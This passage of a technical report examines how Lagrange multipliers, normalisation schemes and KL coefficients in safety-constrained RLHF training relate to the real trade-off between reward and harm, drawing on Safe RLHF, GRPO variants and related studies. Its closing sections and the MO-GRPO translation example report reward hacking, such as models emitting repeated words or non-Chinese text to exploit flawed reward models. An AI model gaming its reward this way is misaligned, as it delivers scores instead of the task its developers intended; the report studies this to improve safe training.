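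If the cost estimate is biased, λ settles at the value for a different limit. Suppose the cost model's estimates for the invented assistant are 0.6 too low on average. Training aims for a measured cost of 1, so the true cost settles at 1.6 and λ settles at 0.5 instead of 2. Such errors can grow during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned reward model with a stronger model that stood in for human judgement. The reward model picked the better of two responses 75.91% of the time when its training data covered the kind of text involved, and 58.10% when it did not. Responses outside that coverage became more common as training went on. The experiment tested reward models, but cost models also learn from human comparisons and could well have the same weakness.

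Random noise averages out in the running total except near zero, where the projection discards downward swings and keeps upward ones. A limit that doesn't bind can therefore still produce a small positive λ.

### Oscillation and the final checkpoint

λ often does not settle. While cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so it is still high when cost returns to the limit. The high penalty then pushes cost well below the limit, λ falls too far, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. In one, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, λ lagged cost by a quarter of a cycle.

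That lag makes the log easy to misread. Under the standard rule, λ changes direction when cost crosses the limit, so λ is at a peak or a trough at the checkpoint where average cost equals the limit, even though that checkpoint seems the natural one to choose. The average of λ over whole cycles is a better estimate of the rate at which reward trades off against cost.

Larger step sizes reduced and eventually removed the oscillations in cost, but they also lowered reward. With a step size of 0.1, λ swung between extremes over the first 500 updates. Cost stayed close to the limit in that run, but λ at any one step was mostly noise. Adding the proportional term kept both cost and λ fairly steady.

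How much PID control helps seems to depend on the task. Ji and colleagues found that it made strongly unsafe episodes less frequent during training. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and standard updates even after a lot of tuning, and none of the Lagrangian methods converged in its robot-arm environment. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several cost limits, only a narrow range of PID settings kept costs reasonably stable near those limits. Oscillation remains a problem, and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes it as frequent in methods that reuse data from earlier policies.

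A policy can break the limit even when λ is correct. The invented assistant's best policy switches from answering all the wiring questions to answering none when λ rises past 2, and the standard update rule moves λ back and forth across that value. The logged λ is almost exactly the correct tradeoff rate, and the policies meet the limit on average, but developers release a single checkpoint, which may be one that answers every question and breaks the limit.

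*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains this gap with a simple game. One player changes x to raise x × y, the other changes y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, the point (x, y) spirals away from the solution, with its distance growing by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Theory guarantees that the average of the points converges, but not that the last point does.

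Their remedy is an optimistic update, which predicts the next policy and multiplier and uses the prediction to correct the step. In the practical version, the update for λ replaces the latest overshoot with twice the latest minus the previous one. Summed over a run, this equals the ordinary running total plus the latest overshoot minus the first, so the change works like adding a proportional term to the log-space rule. This term becomes constant once the overshoot settles, and the conditions for reading λ as a reward-harm tradeoff stay the same.

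Li and colleagues prove that the latest policy and multiplier converge to the solution at a geometric rate if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on sampling and approximation errors. Both proofs assume strict feasibility.

They also tried a problem with one prompt and two responses. The limit allows the more rewarding response at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference policy already gives it, and β is 0.05. The formula from the previous section gives an optimal multiplier of 1. With both step sizes at 0.6, standard updates kept oscillating while optimistic updates converged. For small deviations with simultaneous updates, standard updates should also converge if the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24, because the KL penalty then damps the oscillation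 faster than the updates amplify it.

### A multiplier that keeps growing

If even the safest policy has an average cost above the limit, λ has no value to settle at. Suppose a developer sets the invented assistant's limit at −0.1. The safest policy, declining everything, has a cost of zero, so the overshoot is always at least 0.1 and the standard rule adds at least 0.1 × η to λ at every training step. Under the log-space rule, 1/λ falls steadily towards zero, and λ diverges after about 1,000 steps if it starts at 1 with α = 0.01.

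Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) discuss the same problem in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, for methods that give each state its own multiplier. In critically dangerous states, the multiplier can tend to infinity and cause numerical errors, so they use a fixed penalty coefficient of 5 instead.

Growth in λ can also damage training directly. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), on self-driving cars, compared its method with two Lagrangian ones. It attributes their instability to a rapidly growing λ, which multiplied the policy gradient until the updates became enormous. The policy may then stop improving, which keeps cost above the limit and λ rising even if a safe policy exists. The experiment used one random seed, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

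λ can rise even when the limit is attainable. The policy may still be learning, or the limit may be very tight, as with the multiplier of 17.373 that Chittepu and colleagues estimated near the lowest cost their model could reach. The cost curve helps distinguish these cases from an unattainable limit. If cost is still falling, training may yet meet the limit. If cost has stayed flat above the limit while λ has grown several times over, this training method probably cannot meet it. The bound from the previous section gives another check. At a limit of 1, the assistant's optimal multiplier can be at most 3, so a logged λ of 8 would have to be accumulated overshoot.

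Many programs cap the multiplier's growth, and a multiplier at its cap shows only the number the developer chose. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose its caps by trying fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and taking the largest value up to which the system kept more than 75% of the reward it earned with no penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. On average, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap and then declined slowly, so in most runs the cap probably did not set its value.

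### Safe RLHF and its published curve

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) is a useful test of these ideas because it plots λ beside cost for a real language model. The researchers started with Alpaca-7B and trained it in three rounds. In each round, the latest model generated responses, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the training set.

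Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the third-round model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models seem to have contributed to its results. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

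The published curve plots λ and the moving average of cost over the first round, which had a cost limit of 0, a starting λ of 1 and a step size α of 0.01. Dai and colleagues use it to illustrate that λ falls once the model meets the limit, which avoids pushing harmlessness further at the expense of helpfulness.

A peak in such a curve marks the step at which the moving average of cost came within the limit. The net overshoot up to any step T can also be calculated from the curve, as approximately (1/λ_0 − 1/λ_T) / α. If λ_T were 0.8, for example, the net overshoot would be about −25, meaning that the total shortfall below the limit was larger than the total excess above it.

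The marginal tradeoff between reward and harm is harder to read from the curve. A λ that is still falling has not converged, and a positive value under a log-space rule may be left over from initialization. The curve also does not show how much reward the model lost, or whether the policy was close to optimal for each λ.

The first-round λ also cannot explain the 2.45% in the third round. The later rounds used new reward and cost models, and therefore new units, as well as a stricter limit of −3, a step size four times as large and a different mix of prompts. Even λ curves for all three rounds would not separate the effect of the multiplier from that of the new data.

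Dai and colleagues also trained seven models with fixed coefficients, and GPT-4 compared their responses with Alpaca-7B's. Coefficients of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

In the ideal convex problem with a KL penalty, a fixed coefficient equal to the optimal multiplier would produce the same policy as an adjustable one. Perhaps the right coefficient lay between the tested values. Alternatively, changing λ during training may have led to a policy that no constant weight would have reached. In that case, the final λ would be a poor summary of the trade-off, because the earlier values also shaped the model. Testing seven coefficients with one automated judge is not enough to decide between these explanations.

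### What has replaced it

Researchers have since developed several alternatives to the alternating updates of Safe RLHF. The one-shot method of Huang and colleagues estimates λ before training, so its λ has no training history or step size to interpret. Li and colleagues describe multi-shot methods, which train the policy almost to completion for each λ before changing λ. Their logged multipliers should be closer to the marginal tradeoff between reward and harm because the policy has time to adjust to each λ, but the repeated training takes much more computing power. Du and colleagues kept alternating updates and applied them to training on preference pairs. The GPT-5 training that Yuan and colleagues describe has no multiplier.

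Li and colleagues tested their optimistic update on Safe RLHF's own starting model, with its published reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the standard version was less safe. On test prompts, the same kind of models that had guided its training scored the optimistic version higher for both helpfulness and safety.

The experiment deliberately used large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The results are good evidence that optimistic updates remain stable with large steps, but they give no reason to think that λ was oscillating in the original Safe RLHF runs, where the steps were far smaller.

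## From the logged coefficient to the weight applied in the update

A multiplier λ can settle at the right value and still differ from the weight applied in the parameter update. Only some kinds of rescaling in the training code change the trade-off between reward and cost. Even without rescaling, the size of λ depends on the units of reward and cost.

### Units and learned scores

Suppose a developer multiplies all the invented assistant's costs and the cost limit by 10. Answering a wiring question now has a cost of 30 instead of 3, and the limit is 10 instead of 1. The best policy stays the same, but its multiplier is 0.2 instead of 2, because 6 − 0.2 × 30 = 0. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 instead would raise the multiplier to 20. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the KL coefficient would also have to rise tenfold to keep the behaviour the same.

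The units of cost also affect the path of λ. If a change of units multiplies the costs and their limit by ten, the standard update rule moves λ ten times as far for the same violation, but λ needs to be only a tenth as large to have the same effect. The developer would have to divide the step size by 100 to reproduce the original run.

A simulated environment can measure cost in a concrete unit, such as one collision, but learned scores have no such unit. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. Its reward model's training loss treats the difference between two responses' scores as the log-odds that an annotator prefers one to the other, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. The scale reflects how consistently annotators choose, which can differ from how much more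 helpful one response is.

As in Safe RLHF, the cost model also learns from safety labels, and the developer sets how much weight they get. The reward and cost models each have a regularisation term. Changing any of these settings can change the scale of the scores, so two developers with the same preference data could log quite different multipliers for the same behaviour.

To compare runs with different units, a reader can multiply λ by the standard deviation of cost and divide by the standard deviation of reward, which gives a number without units. Both standard deviations should come from the same set of responses, such as a sample from the reference policy.

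### Division by 1 + λ

Safe RLHF-V keeps a large λ from causing enormous updates by dividing the combined update by 1 + λ:

(reward gradient − λ × cost gradient) / (1 + λ)

A gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. With λ = 1, the reward and cost gradients each have a weight of 0.5. With λ = 9, the reward gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the cost gradient 0.9. The cost weight is always λ times the reward weight, so dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change the trade-off between reward and cost.

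Dividing by 1 + λ changes the weight of the reward and harm terms relative to any term that is not divided. Ji and colleagues add one such term, a loss on ordinary instruction-following examples that helps the model keep its existing abilities. If its coefficient is γ, its weight relative to reward is γ × (1 + λ). As λ rises from 0 to 9, this weight grows tenfold, while the logged γ stays constant.

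They also put the KL penalty into both the reward and the cost. If its coefficient is b in each, lowering the reward and raising the cost, then the KL coefficient relative to reward is b × (1 + λ), which is the value to use in the formula for the optimal multiplier. In the earlier example, an assistant that may answer a risky question 20% of the time had a multiplier of 1.139 with an ordinary KL coefficient of 0.1. With b = 0.1 in both the reward and the cost, the multiplier is 1.322 and the KL coefficient relative to reward is 0.232, although the assistant still answers 20% of the time.

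The paper's main text gives the standard rule for updating λ, with a cap, but its appendix gives Safe RLHF's log-space rule, without one. The published curve reaches the cap early, oscillates and then declines to zero, which fits the standard rule better. A reader would need the code to be sure which rule produced the curve.

### Rescaling by gradient size

Spoor and colleagues used a scaling method from Stooke and colleagues that also equalises the strength of the two gradients. The update is:

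(reward gradient − λ × ρ × cost gradient) / (1 + λ)

Here ρ is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient, smoothed with a moving average. The original symbol is β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient. The cost-to-reward weight in the update is λ × ρ. If the reward gradient is four times as long as the cost gradient, a logged λ of 1 means an applied weight of 4.

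Scaling by ρ is meant to give λ the same meaning across tasks, with reward and cost pulling equally at λ = 1. Multiplying all costs by 10 divides ρ by 10 and leaves λ unchanged. But most of the information about the tradeoff between reward and harm in the original units is then in ρ. If training settles exactly at a binding limit, the reward and cost terms must cancel, so they must be equally long. Provided neither gradient is zero, ρ makes them equally long only when λ = 1. So with exact gradients, λ would settle at 1 whatever the shadow price, and ρ would settle at the shadow price. For the invented assistant at a limit of 1, the logged values would be λ = 1 and ρ = 2.

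Real gradients are noisy estimates, and the noise adds to both lengths, so λ can settle at a different value. Spoor and colleagues did get different trade-offs from fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. Still, a log that contains λ without ρ omits a factor that could be large and change during the run.

### Normalising within a group of responses

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

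With both a reward and a cost, the program can either combine them and then standardise the total, or standardise each one and then combine them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared the two orders in training with adjustable multipliers. For a response with reward R and cost C, the advantages are:

Combining first: [(R − mean R) − λ × (C − mean C)] / σ_S

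Standardising first: (R − mean R) / σ_R − λ × (C − mean C) / σ_C

All means and standard deviations are for one group, and σ_S is the standard deviation of R − λC.

Combining reward and cost before standardising keeps the weight of raw cost relative to raw reward at λ within every group, because both terms are divided by the same standard deviation. That standard deviation differs between groups, so a group whose combined scores vary little counts for more than it would in the original Lagrangian. Standardising reward and cost separately before combining them changes the relative weight to λ × σ_R / σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of reward and cost within the group, so the weight varies from group to group.

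For example, in a group of eight responses, four succeed at the task, and one of those four also breaks a safety rule. Reward is 1 for success, cost is 1 for a violation, and λ is 1. The standard deviations are 0.5 for reward and about 0.331 for cost.

| Response | Number in group | Advantage, combining first | Advantage, standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless success | 3 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
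| Harmful success | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Harmless failure | 4 | −0.77 | −0.62 |

Combining reward and penalty before standardising gives the harmful success the same advantage as a harmless failure, as a weight of 1 should. The harmful success scores much lower if each is standardised first, because success then raises the advantage by 2 while a violation lowers it by 3.02, making the raw weight about 1.5.

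That weight grows as violations become rarer. If half of the eight responses broke the rule, it would be 1. If one response in a group of 16 broke the rule and half of the 16 succeeded, it would be about 2.1. So as a system gets safer, the update penalizes each remaining violation in a group more heavily, even if λ stays the same.

The rule that adjusts λ still compares the raw average cost with the limit, so the limit means the same thing whether or not standardising comes first. When it does come first, the settled λ no longer corresponds to the shadow price, because the raw weight differs between groups. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this approach does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but they recommend it because training responds to λ more predictably.

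### Why combining first can distort the weights

Girgis and colleagues rewrite the first formula in terms of standardised reward and cost. The weight on standardised cost is λ × σ_C / σ_S, and the weight on standardised reward is σ_R / σ_S. Because σ_S depends on λ, changing the multiplier for one harm also changes the weights on reward and on every other harm.

In the group of eight, increasing λ from 1 to 4 raises the weight on standardised cost only from 0.68 to 1.08, while the weight on standardised reward falls from 1.03 to 0.41. The ratio of cost weight to reward weight still quadruples, but most of the change comes from the lower weight on reward.

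The effect is most extreme in groups where either reward or cost does not vary. If every response in a group has the same cost, the cost term vanishes and the division restores reward to full strength, however small its weight. If every response fails at the task, the reward term vanishes and the cost gets full strength even when λ is tiny.

The second case may explain a result from a simple simulation in which an agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid to a goal while keeping its battery charged and avoiding lava, which covered 20% of the tiles. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal. Combining first reduced lava visits almost to the minimum even when Girgis and colleagues fixed the lava weight at 0.01. Early in training, many groups probably contained no success, and in those groups 0.01 would have acted like a much larger weight. With standardising first, lava visits declined gradually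 as the weight rose.

They then let training adjust the multipliers, with a limit of 1% for both lava and low battery. These multipliers and the reward weight always sum to one, so a logged cost weight of 0.9 beside a reward weight of 0.1 means a ratio of 9. Combining first pushed both violation rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though the logged multipliers for lava and low battery stayed small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier. About 150,000 steps into training, the effective weights on lava and on the goal swapped order, so someone reading the log would have been wrong even about which mattered more. Standardising first let the violation rates rise towards the limit, and the agent used the allowance to reach its goal more reliably.

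The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The reward covered qualities such as progress and comfort. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. Stage 1 of the test used real scenes, and Stage 2 used synthetic ones in which the car had to recover from a poor position.

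| Training | Share staying on drivable area, Stage 1 | Overall score, Stage 1 | Overall score, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, combining first | 0.643 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, standardising first | 0.765 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adjusted multipliers, combining first | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adjusted multipliers, standardising first | 0.928 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
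| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Under both orders, the car left the drivable area more often than before reinforcement learning, and combining first was much worse. Someone who saw the fixed weights in the table would expect a cautious car, because staying on the drivable area has a weight of 0.8 and driving quality only 0.05.

With adjusted multipliers, standardising first did better in both stages. The results have no error bars, so the 0.031 gap in Stage 1 is weaker evidence than the 0.080 gap in Stage 2. PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that uses a second network to estimate future reward and cost, had the highest Stage 2 score. Standardising first seems to fix a problem with group normalisation, and a method that does not normalise by group can do just as well.

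In the combining-first run, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, and the weight on reward fell almost to zero. The car still never reached the 99% target during training. Its progress along the route, which only the reward encouraged, kept increasing for a long time and then declined slowly. This may be partly because the division would have restored the reward to full strength in groups whose responses all had the same costs. Someone reading this log would conclude that safety had extreme priority, but the car's behaviour did not show that.

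When standardising came first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell along with its weight. Around step 2,500, collisions became more frequent, and the collision multiplier rose sharply while the drivable-area multiplier dropped.

### Fixed weights on standardised scores

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) use the same ordering without adjustable multipliers. They standardise each reward within the group, then add the results with equal weights. They prove that combining the rewards before standardising makes the advantage correlate most strongly with the reward that varies most. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage are then about 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising first makes both about 0.71.

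One MO-GRPO experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Combining the rewards before normalizing them gave them equal nominal weights, but the model learned to raise the readability reward by not writing Chinese. Non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves MO-GRPO's ranking of responses unchanged. This removes the problem of arbitrary units, but it also means that choosing equal weights is no longer a judgment about how much a unit of harm matters. The researchers warn that equal weighting may be wrong when objectives differ in priority, as safety and style may.

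The researchers tried a variant that measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an existing dataset, and keeps them fixed. It also avoided the translation failure but performed slightly worse. Its logs are easier to interpret because the raw weight is λ × σ_R / σ_C with the same two standard deviations for every group. However, statistics from one dataset may not suit another, and the researchers found that this could make learning unstable.

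A simpler option is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. The sum over groups then keeps the weights of the original Lagrangian, so λ keeps its ordinary meaning. But models can train badly this way. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this option on models learning to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The smaller model learned to make better tool calls but produced the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

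GDPO standardises each reward within its group, multiplies the results by fixed weights, adds them and then standardises the totals across the batch. The last step divides every total by the same number, so it does not change the ratio between one reward and another. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent, with a weighted sum of standardised advantages. Published weights from such systems apply to rewards measured in standard deviations, not in their original units.

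Even in those units, a change in weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. On problems from the AIME competition, halving the length weight changed the share of overlong answers by only 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. The share changed clearly only when they cut the weight to a quarter. They attribute this to the length target being much easier to meet than correctness, so the model optimized length first at almost any weight.

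Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, offer a more general account. They prove that for a small training step, an objective improves if it has a positive covariance with the combined score, and worsens if the covariance is negative. Applied to cost, average harm falls only if:

λ > covariance of reward and cost / variance of cost

In the group of eight, where the one violation came from a successful response, this threshold is 0.57. With λ at 0.5, the update would penalise harm but still make violations more likely. If the violation had come from a failed response, the update would make violations less likely even at λ = 0. The threshold depends on what the model currently writes, so it can change during training while λ stays the same.

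The effect of a weight also differs between models. Lu and Jiang trained small models for accuracy, brevity and clarity with nine weighting methods. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while brevity and clarity improved. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, this happened only with fixed linear weights. A logged weight that worked for one model is therefore weak evidence about how it would work for another.

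Some systems apply weights both before and after normalisation. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that must end its trip with the battery near a target charge. A multiplier λ penalises a missed target inside the score that the program normalises. A second weight, K, penalises it again afterwards, and K rises or falls depending on how many trips meet the target. Until a cap on the second penalty applies, the raw weight on each unit of error is:

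λ + K × (divisor used in the normalisation) / (tolerated error)

The divisor is usually the group's standard deviation, with a floor that keeps it above zero. The controller met the target in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. Removing either λ or K made it perform worse, and a log containing only λ would omit K.

### Products and gates

GPT-5's safety training, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, multiplies a helpfulness score h by a safety score s. For any one response, a small loss of helpfulness lowers the product by s per unit, and a small gain in safety raises it by h per unit. These changes cancel at an exchange rate of h / s units of helpfulness per unit of safety.

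The rate is 2 for a response with h = 0.8 and s = 0.4, and 0.5 for one with h = 0.4 and s = 0.8. So the reward favours safety most strongly in responses that are very helpful but unsafe. In percentage terms the rate is always the same, since a 1% loss in one score cancels a 1% gain in the other.

Multiplying every safety score by a constant therefore leaves the percentage rate unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If the safety model rated everything 0.1 higher, the first response would have a rate of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 instead of 2. With a weighted sum, the same shift would not change which response scores higher. To reconstruct the trade-off from a product, an auditor would need each response's scores and a fixed definition of zero for each score.

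A gate gives a reward only when some condition holds. For example, the overall driving score that Girgis and colleagues used multiplies driving quality by several terms that are each 0 or 1, so a single at-fault collision makes the score for that scene zero. If the chance of a violation is v and quality averages q in the remaining scenes, the average score is (1 − v) × q. Differentiating while holding the average score constant gives a tradeoff rate of q / (1 − v) units of quality for each unit of v. With q = 0.8 and v = 0.1, reducing violations by one percentage point offsets a loss of about 0.009 in quality.

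When the researchers trained the car directly on the gated score with GRPO, the share of Stage 1 scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 0.953 to 0.897, and the overall score fell from 0.651 to 0.612. This happened even though the gate looks stricter on paper than any penalty, because good driving can never make up for a collision. The researchers attribute the drop to the sparse training signal. When every response in a group commits some violation, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

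Gates can work well when they make the reward for the easier goal depend on meeting the harder one. Liu and colleagues gave their length reward only to correct answers. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight was now a usable control. On AIME, with GDPO and equal weights, the gate raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

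Meta's Llama 2 switched between two reward models. It used the safety score as the reward for prompts tagged as risky and for responses that scored low on safety, and the helpfulness score for everything else. Only one score counts at a time, so the local exchange rate between them is zero or infinite. The prompt tags and the safety threshold determine the trade-off, and raising the threshold would mean more responses were scored on safety alone, without changing any weight.

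## What a KL coefficient does and does not say about harm

In many language-model training logs, the KL coefficient β is the only penalty weight. It applies to drift from the reference policy, not to harm, so it is the amount of reward that training required for each unit of drift.

### Reward per unit of drift

With no cost term, the formula given earlier for the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r / β) and then rescales the results. Take two responses to the same prompt, a and b, with a reward difference of Δ. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the rescaling, and taking logarithms gives:

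ln [π(a) / π(b)] = ln [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + Δ / β

Training therefore shifts the log-odds between the two responses by Δ / β. Log-odds computed with the natural logarithm are measured in nats, so β is in units of reward per nat. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 shifts the log-odds by 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 148. With β = 0.05, the same difference multiplies them by about 22,000.

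The same unit measures how far a policy falls short of the best one on the objective. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this shortfall equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the best policy. At β = 0.05, a policy 2 nats from the best one scores 0.1 units lower.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate rewards from probabilities. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way to calculate the value of each possible next token from the trained and reference probabilities. An auditor with access to both models could do something similar. Suppose the reference policy answers a risky question 50% of the time and the trained policy answers it 10% of the time. The log-odds of answering have fallen by 2.197, so at β = 0.1 answering must have scored about 0.22 less than refusing. That figure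 combines helpfulness, any harm penalty and everything else in the reward.

Inferring a reward difference from a KL coefficient also assumes that training reached the best policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested this with a known reward function and found a significant gap between the trained policy and the best one after 2 million training episodes, which further training largely closed. If training stops early, the policy has usually moved too little, so the implied reward difference would be too small.

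Readers also need to check what the symbol means. Brown and colleagues write the KL coefficient as τ, while *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes it as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

### β as the price of a drift budget

Developers can also set a limit on KL divergence and let training find β. In that case β is a Lagrange multiplier, and under the conditions given earlier it equals the reward gained from allowing one more nat of divergence.

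For example, suppose the reference policy answers half the time, and the reward is 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. With a KL budget of 0.368 nats, the trained policy can answer 90% of the time. The β that produces this policy is 1 / ln 9, or 0.455, and raising the budget by 0.01 nats adds about 0.0045 to average reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used a budget of this kind when they trained GPT-2 on human comparisons to continue stories in a given style. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β with this rule:

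e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β_old × (1 + 0.1 × e)

β rises when drift is above the target and falls when it is below. Because of the clipping, a policy 20% over the target and a policy 300% over it both raise β by 2%, and β needs at least 35 updates to double. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for happy text.

The logarithm of β changes by about 0.1 × e at each update, so the logged β depends on its starting value and the sum of the clipped overshoots. As with λ, β approximates the reward gained per extra nat of KL allowed only once it has settled and the policy is close to the best one for that β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 on samples from the reference policy, so their β is in standard deviations of reward per nat. If β has to rise to hold the target, the reward is pushing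 the policy harder away from the reference policy, which could be towards more harmful responses or safer ones.

Researchers still use adaptive control of β. *ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text classification and sets a minimum and a maximum for β. These limits call for the same caution as a cap on λ. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) selects a β for each pair of responses in the training data and uses the batch average as the next baseline, so one logged value can represent many different weights.

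### Why drift is a poor measure of harm

The KL penalty depends on how much probabilities change, whatever the responses contain. The table compares three invented changes.

| Change from the reference policy | KL divergence in nats | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer becomes more common, from 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 | 0.0007 |
| A harmful answer becomes rarer, from 50% to 1% | 0.637 | 0.032 |
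| A harmless change of style adds 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens | 10 | 0.5 |

Making the harmful answer ten times as common adds almost no KL divergence. Nearly eliminating a common harmful answer adds about 45 times as much, and the change of style adds about 700 times as much. The style figure is reasonable, since Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for making story continuations of only 24 tokens happier.

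Length explains much of the difference, because the penalty adds up over tokens. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers models that write out a solution and then decide whether to keep it. It argues that the penalty constrains the writing much more than the decision, because a solution attempt can contribute hundreds of terms to the penalty and the decision contributes only one. The choice between answering and refusing may be similar, because a few opening tokens often settle it. But one token can still add a lot to the penalty if its probability changes enough. Taking a response from 0.1% to near certainty adds about 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, however short the response is.

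In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a programming error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The combined effect was to train the model towards text that people rated badly while still keeping it close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The KL term kept the text fluent but did not prevent its content from becoming harmful.

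A KL coefficient can still affect a multiplier that does measure harm, because loosening the harm limit may also change the KL penalty (see "When a Lagrange multiplier equals the price of a stricter harm limit").

### Drift and reward hacking

The main reason for penalising drift is that reward models make mistakes, which a policy can exploit to get a high score without doing the task well. This is called reward hacking. When Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words that their sentiment reward scored highly. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a policy with one reward model and judged it with a stronger one, called the gold model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the training reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell (recounted in Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally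 Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

More recent experiments show that whether a KL penalty helps depends on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to give low scores where it is uncertain. The policy was much better with a KL penalty when trained on the ordinary model, but better without one when trained on the pessimistic model.

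Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using either a program or a language model to judge the final answer. Their alternative to the KL penalty, gradient regularisation, steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the parameters change slightly.

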